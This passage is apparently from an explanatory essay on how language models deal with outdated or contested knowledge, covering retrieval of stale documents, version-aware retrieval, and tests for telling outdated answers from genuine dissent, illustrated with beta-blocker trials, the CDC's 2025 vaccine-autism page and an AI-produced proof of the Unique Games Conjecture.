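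The researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o a collection with one current document and two outdated ones for each question in law and medicine. When the dates were accurate, reordering the documents lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but it stayed above 50% in every case. Without dates, the effect ranged from lowering the rate by 4 points to raising it by about 1. When the dates were wrong, the program never chose the current document.

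Using a language model to rank the documents would not avoid the problem. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content* (2025) describes adding artificial publication dates to passages without changing their content. All seven models tested ranked passages higher when they had newer dates. When asked which of two passages was more relevant, Llama 3 8B reversed more than a quarter of its choices once the passages had dates. This is consistent with the finding that dates alone changed little, because a date makes it easy to choose between two documents but helps much less in deciding whether a single document has expired.

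### Keeping track of versions

A more reliable approach is to record which documents are versions of one another. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Version 2.1 added a setting called "bias" to one of its components. When someone asks about this setting in version 2.0, ordinary retrieval ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages discuss the setting and so match the question better.

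Their system labels every passage with its document and version. A language model identifies which document and version a question concerns, and the system then searches only the passages with those labels. The system also compares each version with the next and stores the differences as separate entries, so it can answer a question about when something changed even if no version mentions the change.

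With GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy on 869 questions about software manuals rose from 40.5% with ordinary retrieval to 94.4%. On 547 questions about amended British laws, it rose from 24.5% to 74.8%. Most of the benefit came from the labels, since a simple filter that used them without the stored differences reached 85.5% on the software questions. The stored differences helped most with changes that no document mentioned, raising accuracy from 59% to 86%.

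These results come from well-kept archives, and many of the questions named the version they were about. A parent would not name a version, though a system could use the latest one by default. A harder problem is that Stuhlmann and colleagues assume that a document's versions follow one another in a single line. The peanut advice did not, because the 2017 guideline came from a different body than the Academy's report. An index of versions would treat the guideline as an unrelated document unless someone recorded the connection.

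Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes storing such connections, along with the dates between which each passage is valid. In a small test on invented company policies, this and other changes to the ranking reduced the share of outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3%. That is weak evidence for how the system would perform on real guidelines. The default settings would also work poorly for medicine. They halve a passage's freshness score every 30 days even if it is still valid, so a guideline would lose nearly all of that score within a year, although half of such guidelines last more than five years.

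### When following the document pays

The counts from Ahmed and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when a model should follow whatever it retrieves. On its own, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56 of the 87 medical questions correctly. With an instruction to follow the document, it answered 86 correctly after reading a current one. After reading an outdated one it kept 19 of its correct answers, and probably gained none. If a share s of the retrieved documents are current, the expected number of correct answers is

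86 × s + 19 × (1 − s)

This is more than 56 when more than about 55% of the documents are current. GPT-5.5 answered 83 questions correctly alone, but only 9 of those answers were still correct after it read outdated documents. Even if it answered all 87 questions correctly with current documents, following the documents it found would improve its score only if more than about 95% of them were current.

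A model that answers well from memory needs much more accurate documents before always following them improves its score. But when the advice is newer than the model's training text, the model has almost no correct answers to lose, so even an unreliable search is likely to help.

The case for trusting a retrieved document over what the model learned in training is strong when someone maintains the collection, such as a hospital library that removes each guideline when its replacement arrives, but weak on the open web, where nobody removes the old leaflets. A developer who tells a model to follow its documents becomes responsible for checking that they still apply, because the model is unlikely to check.

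The results support the aim of having models weigh their sources more than they support the way models do it now. Models that trust every document do serious harm, but models left to weigh documents on their own rely too much on dates and web addresses. They do better when a separate step makes them assess each page, and better still when the prompt states when the advice expired. Publishers could provide much of that information by marking old pages with the date the advice stopped applying and a link to the replacement. The Academy could do this for its own statement from 2000, but not for the leaflets that clinics copied from it.

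## Can outdated knowledge be told from genuine dissent?

When a model contradicts current experts, it may be repeating what they believed before they changed their minds, or it may have a real objection to their present view. A developer would want to correct an outdated answer but might learn something from a good objection. There are four possible explanations:

- outdated knowledge, if the new evidence was missing from the model's training text, or so rare there that the old answer still wins;
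- genuine dissent, if the model can describe the experts' current evidence and reasons accurately but has an objection to them;
- an official shift, if an agency has changed its statement while the evidence and most specialists' views have stayed the same;
- plain error, if the model has misremembered something or accepted a claim that experts never made.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model is persuaded, so in practice genuine dissent has to mean a pattern of behaviour. A dissenting model gives the same answer however users word the question, raises an objection about the new evidence, and would change its answer if given better evidence.

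### Why confidence and fluency don't help

A model can be very confident in old advice that its training text often repeated, but it could be just as confident in a sound objection or in a false claim that many websites copied. By Bayes' rule, a confident tone is evidence for one of these explanations only if that explanation makes confidence more likely than the others do, and all three can produce it.

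Fluent explanations are no better as a guide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a hoax involving fake papers about an invented medical condition. The papers mentioned a nonexistent university and city, and included a line stating that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were citing the condition as real to people who described their symptoms. The newspaper also describes a January 2026 study in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims and the worst accepted more than half, although developers have since updated many of the models.

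A cautious tone can mislead too. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five subjects, including vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They judged 49.6% of the 250 responses problematic, as eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports, and some of those responses hedged by giving scientific and unscientific claims equal weight. When a response describes a question as "debated", it may reflect a current dispute, one that has ended, or one that never existed.

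### Five tests

Scoring answers against current advice cannot separate the explanations, because an outdated answer, a well-argued objection and a slip all count as wrong. *AusClinBench* also sorted some wrong answers by origin, which separates old advice from some plain errors but leaves no place for dissent. Five other tests are more useful, since the explanations predict different results for each:

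| Test | Outdated knowledge | Genuine dissent | Official shift | Plain error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for the newest evidence and the experts' reason for changing | Only older studies | An accurate account, then a specific objection | No new evidence, and specialists who have not changed | A vague or invented account |
| Supply the new evidence without the verdict | Answer changes | Answer stays, with an objection to the evidence | Answer stays | No clear pattern |
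| Compare models with different cutoffs | Later models give the new answer | Later models still disagree | Later models still disagree with the agency | No link to the cutoff |
| Compare the argument with what experts said before the change | Same argument, new evidence missing | Argument deals with the new evidence | Same argument, still current | Matches neither |
| Check the result directly | Model is wrong | Model may be right or wrong | Model is right, if the specialists are | Model is wrong |

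A model trained on text from before 2008 could not describe the LEAP trial of early peanut feeding, so asking for the newest evidence would show that its knowledge is outdated. The tester has to turn off web search, or the model could look the trial up. The question also should not reveal that the advice changed, because a model asked why experts reversed themselves may invent a reason. Asking why experts reversed advice that never changed would show how often this happens. A model may still omit a study it has learned about, or summarise a study accurately while giving an answer it picked up from older text.

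A tester could give the model the LEAP trial's methods and allergy rates without the researchers' conclusions. A model with outdated knowledge should then change its answer. But a dissenting model might change its answer too, because models tend to follow documents, even outdated ones. A changed answer therefore proves little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outdated model changes its answer 95% of the time and a dissenting model does so 70% of the time. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a changed answer would raise the probability of outdated knowledge from 50% to only 58%.

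An unchanged answer is more informative. With the same numbers, 5% of outdated models and 30% of dissenting ones would keep their answer, so the probability of dissent would rise to 86%. That figure is probably too high, because a strong memory of the old answer can also make a model ignore a document. Conversely, a model may change its answer simply because it was given a document. To check for this, the tester runs a second trial with a very weak study that favours the new answer, such as one with a dozen infants and no comparison group. If the model changes its answer just as readily, it is following documents without weighing them.

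Comparing models with different cutoffs works best when they come from one developer and are about the same size, because newer models are usually more capable. Even then, a later model may give the old answer because older text still outweighs newer text in its training data, which would look like dissent. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train them on many of the same web pages.

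An argument's content can also help date it. A model that defends peanut avoidance by citing the American Academy of Pediatrics' statement from 2000, without mentioning LEAP, is repeating an argument from before the change. A model that points out that LEAP enrolled only infants with severe eczema or egg allergy is making an objection nobody could have made before the trial, and a fair one if the question concerns other infants. But an old argument can still be right if the new evidence doesn't address it. A model can also copy an up-to-date objection from a critic's blog, which makes the dissent the critic's rather than the model's.

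A reader can check some results directly by running a program, redoing a calculation or having a computer verify a proof. This settles which answer is right, but not why the model gave it, since a model can guess correctly or raise a careful objection that turns out to be wrong.

Testers should ask for the model's own account before supplying any evidence, and should start a new conversation for each attempt, because anything already in the prompt can affect the next answer. They also need to repeat each question, since a single answer may be a fluke.

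### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload. For decades doctors have prescribed them after heart attacks, usually for life, according to EBSCO's *Beta-Blockers After Myocardial Infarction (MI) in Patients With Low/Normal Ejection Fraction (EF)*. Recent trials have cast doubt on whether patients whose hearts still pump normally need them. Doctors measure pumping by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pushes out. A fraction of at least 50% counts as preserved, and 40% to 49% as mildly reduced.

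The trials did not all agree. REDUCE-AMI, published in 2024, randomly assigned more than 5,000 patients with a preserved ejection fraction to long-term beta-blocker treatment or none. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Are Beta-Blockers Always Beneficial After a Myocardial Infarction?* reports no difference in deaths or new heart attacks after a median of 3.5 years. BETAMI-DANBLOCK, a combined Norwegian and Danish trial published in August 2025, also included patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction. According to EBSCO's summary, beta-blockers in that trial slightly reduced later heart attacks but not deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β?* (2026) cautions that the trial's results may not apply to other beta-blockers and doses.

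In *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025), researchers pooled individual records from five trials, including REDUCE-AMI and the relevant patients from BETAMI and DANBLOCK. All 17,801 patients had an ejection fraction of at least 50% and no other reason to take the drugs. The researchers followed them for a median of 3.6 years, with these results:

| Outcome | Beta-blocker (8,831 patients) | No beta-blocker (8,970 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
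| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, heart attack or heart failure | 717 | 748 | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
| Death from any cause | 335 | 326 | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.21) |
| Heart attack | 360 | 407 | 0.89 (0.77 to 1.03) |
| Heart failure | 75 | 87 | 0.87 (0.64 to 1.19) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug. All four intervals include 1, so the trials did not establish a benefit, but they do not exclude a small one.

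Patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction seem to be different. The limbic's *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* reports that a pooled analysis of four trials supported beta-blockers for this group. That may be why the results of BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which included such patients, were more favourable to the drugs than those of REDUCE-AMI, which did not. The 2024 ABYSS trial tested whether patients already taking beta-blockers could stop, and did not show that stopping was as safe as continuing. Evidence that new patients may not need the drug therefore doesn't show that patients already taking it should stop.

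Guidelines also differ. According to the AAFP, the 2023 American guideline on chronic coronary disease no longer recommends long-term beta-blockers except for patients with heart failure, a heart attack in the past year or another specific reason. The 2025 Australian guideline recommends them for patients whose hearts pump poorly and treats patients with preserved pumping separately. Yet *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (2026), an analysis of another of the pooled trials, states that current guidelines recommend the drugs after a heart attack regardless of ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps. In the United States, that can be true only for roughly the first year after the attack.

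Suppose a model recommends long-term beta-blockers for every heart attack survivor. If it cites only trials from decades ago and cannot describe recent ones, its knowledge is very probably outdated. Other models from the same developer could support that conclusion if those with training cutoffs before 2024 gave the same advice and those with later cutoffs distinguished between patients by ejection fraction.

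A model that takes the pooled results into account could still defend the drugs. It might cite the 4.1% of treated patients who had another heart attack, compared with 4.5% of the others. If that difference is real, treating about 220 patients for the length of the trials would prevent one heart attack. An opponent could reply that chance can explain the difference and that slightly more treated patients died, though chance can explain that too. The model's defense would be genuine dissent from the trial researchers' conclusion, and a cardiologist could reasonably hold the same view.

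A tester could also give the model the table without the researchers' conclusion, then an altered version in which beta-blockers clearly prevented deaths. If the model recommended the drugs equally strongly both times, the results had little effect on its answer.

These tests can show that a model lacks information about the recent trials, but not whether a well-informed model is wrong to recommend the drugs, because the evidence does not rule out a small benefit and the guidelines disagree. The results are also ambiguous when a model cites a guideline and leaves out the trials, since it may lack information about them or may be deferring to a panel that has not yet acted on them.

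### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. That day it replaced the page. The new text, *Autism and Vaccines*, states that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence because research has not ruled out infant vaccines as a possible cause. It also states that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link.

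The CDC based the change on the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. It listed official reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines containing a pertussis component. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, it acknowledged that reviews had found strong evidence of no association, but objected that the studies were observational. It also noted that autism diagnoses had risen along with the number of infant vaccines, but conceded that correlation does not prove causation.

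Part of the CDC's case is accurate. Reviewers did call the evidence on some individual vaccines insufficient, and researchers have not tested every vaccine separately. But insufficient evidence about a vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, from the fact-checking project FactCheck.org, explains that scientists instead tested each proposed cause in turn. Studies of the MMR vaccine, a mercury-based preservative, aluminium, and the total number of vaccine ingredients that stimulate the immune system repeatedly found no link to autism. A randomised trial of MMR would be unethical because doctors would have to withhold a vaccine they know to be effective.

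The CDC's use of a Danish study of aluminium shows the problem with its argument. The study covered more than 1.2 million children and found no association with autism. From its supplementary material, the CDC picked out a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born from 2007 to 2018. The journal's editor replied that the study's secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect, about 27 of those would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and about half of them would point towards harm.

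Some of the CDC's other evidence is also weak. In a formal request for correction, the toxicologist Erica Larson (2025) reported that the claim that about half of surveyed parents blame vaccines came from a survey with 77 responses, in which 42 parents cited immunisation. A hepatitis B vaccine study that the CDC cites included only 33 children with autism, nine of whom had received the vaccine.

Specialists overwhelmingly rejected the new text. According to Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. Autism researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025) also objected, though one of them, the epidemiologist Maureen Durkin,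 still considered most of the agency's other information on autism accurate. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, said the agency's scientists had no part in the change. She had resigned three months earlier, but current officials told reporters the same thing, according to FactCheck.org.

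The claim is still on the website, and so is the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. The footnote at first stated that the CDC had kept the heading because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, but it now states that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that Cassidy agreed in July 2026 to support the nominee for CDC director after the agency altered its statement, although the new version still called the old claim not evidence-based. By mid-August, the health department's own research had produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism, according to Seitz and Armour (2026) in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*.

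Applying the tests would require asking a model both whether vaccines cause autism and what the CDC's page states about it. A model whose training text ended in mid-2025 would answer the medical question correctly but get the CDC's position wrong. Its medical answer would contradict the agency because the agency had changed its position, and it would misreport that position because its knowledge was outdated. Its developer should correct only what it reports about the CDC.

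Asking the model for the newest evidence works well here because it leads to the Danish study, which found no association, and to official reviews from years before the change. The CDC's text contains no new evidence strong enough to overturn the specialists' conclusion. Giving the model the Danish results without telling it what to conclude should also leave its answer unchanged.

Comparing the model's argument with older ones could mislead a tester. A model that defends vaccines with the arguments specialists used in 2024 looks outdated, but specialists still use those arguments because the evidence has not changed. Comparing the model with ones that have later training cutoffs could also mislead. If a developer's newer models began to treat the question as open, the cause could be widespread copying of the CDC's text rather than new evidence.

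The February 2025 audit of chatbots included vaccines, but it came nine months before the CDC's change, so it cannot show whether the new text affected their answers. America.gov, a chatbot the White House launched in September 2026, allows a more direct test because it is advertised as drawing its answers only from official government sources. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and reported both right and wrong answers.

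Restricting a chatbot to official sources excludes specialists' objections, which makes a shift in the official position harder to detect. The chatbot's answers may also be inconsistent, depending on which official page it retrieves. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reports that when the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still stated that studies showed no link.

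The tests therefore give a clear result when the question is whether vaccines in general cause autism. A model that answers no, and can describe the evidence, agrees with specialists rather than with the CDC, which changed its statement without new evidence of a link. The tests are less decisive about narrower claims. A model that calls the research on one infant vaccine limited may be repeating the CDC's page, or accurately reporting what the official reviews found. The tester would have to check whether the model also explains that limited research on one vaccine gives no reason to suspect a link.

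### The Unique Games Conjecture

In mathematics, people can settle a disagreement by checking directly, without deferring to experts. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles made of variables and rules. Each variable takes one of k values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. With three values, for example, a rule might require y to take the value after x's, with the first value following the third.

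It is easy to find out whether all the rules can hold at once. A program tries each value for one variable and follows the rules to the variables linked to it, repeating this for any separate part of the puzzle. The difficulty comes when some of the rules have to be broken. The conjecture states that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is some k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

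- those in which some choice of values satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules;
- those in which no choice satisfies more than a share δ.

With both numbers at 0.01, the task is to tell puzzles that are 99% solvable from puzzles that are at most 1% solvable. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture matters because it implies that many other optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method already does.

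OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. A model with an earlier training cutoff would call the conjecture open, which was correct at its cutoff. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both have earlier cutoffs, even though they came out the month after the proof. If these models and their predecessors all answered from memory that the conjecture was open, their agreement would not be evidence that it was, because their training data could not have included the proof.

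The explanation here is plainly outdated knowledge, and asking for the newest evidence would confirm it. A model with a cutoff in the last days before the release might have been harder to classify. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of an AI proof were circulating by then, and that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. A model that had learned of the rumours and the new result would still have been right to call the conjecture open.

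The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematics, so people can accept the result without trusting OpenAI or a panel of mathematicians. In Lean, every definition, statement and step is written in a formal language, and a small core program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. If the reasoning has a gap, the check fails, however persuasive the surrounding text is.

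The day after this proof's release, readers could not have judged it by its style or by expert opinion. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs in OpenAI's release. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, texted him that the paper "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The proof was correct despite its confusing style, so readers who trusted clear writing would have been misled, as they would have been by the clear, well-written leaflets that gave the old, mistaken peanut advice.

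If a model with web search objected to the proof, a tester could ask it which step fails. Lean has accepted every step, so an objection to the reasoning would be an error. An objection that the proof is hard to follow, or that mathematicians learn little from it about why the result is true, could be genuine dissent, but about the proof's value rather than the conjecture's truth.

People can still misunderstand what a formal check has established. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about a later OpenAI result. Reading the definitions and the final statement takes far less work than following the whole proof, and a reader can also have Lean list any extra assumptions. The theorem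 shows only that these puzzles are NP-hard, which would not rule out a fast method if every problem with easily checked solutions turned out to be easy to solve.

Many of the results that OpenAI released with this one had no Lean version. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of the release, marks the results that have one and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". If a model disputes a result that has no Lean version, the tester again has to weigh its objection against the judgement of mathematicians who have read the proof.
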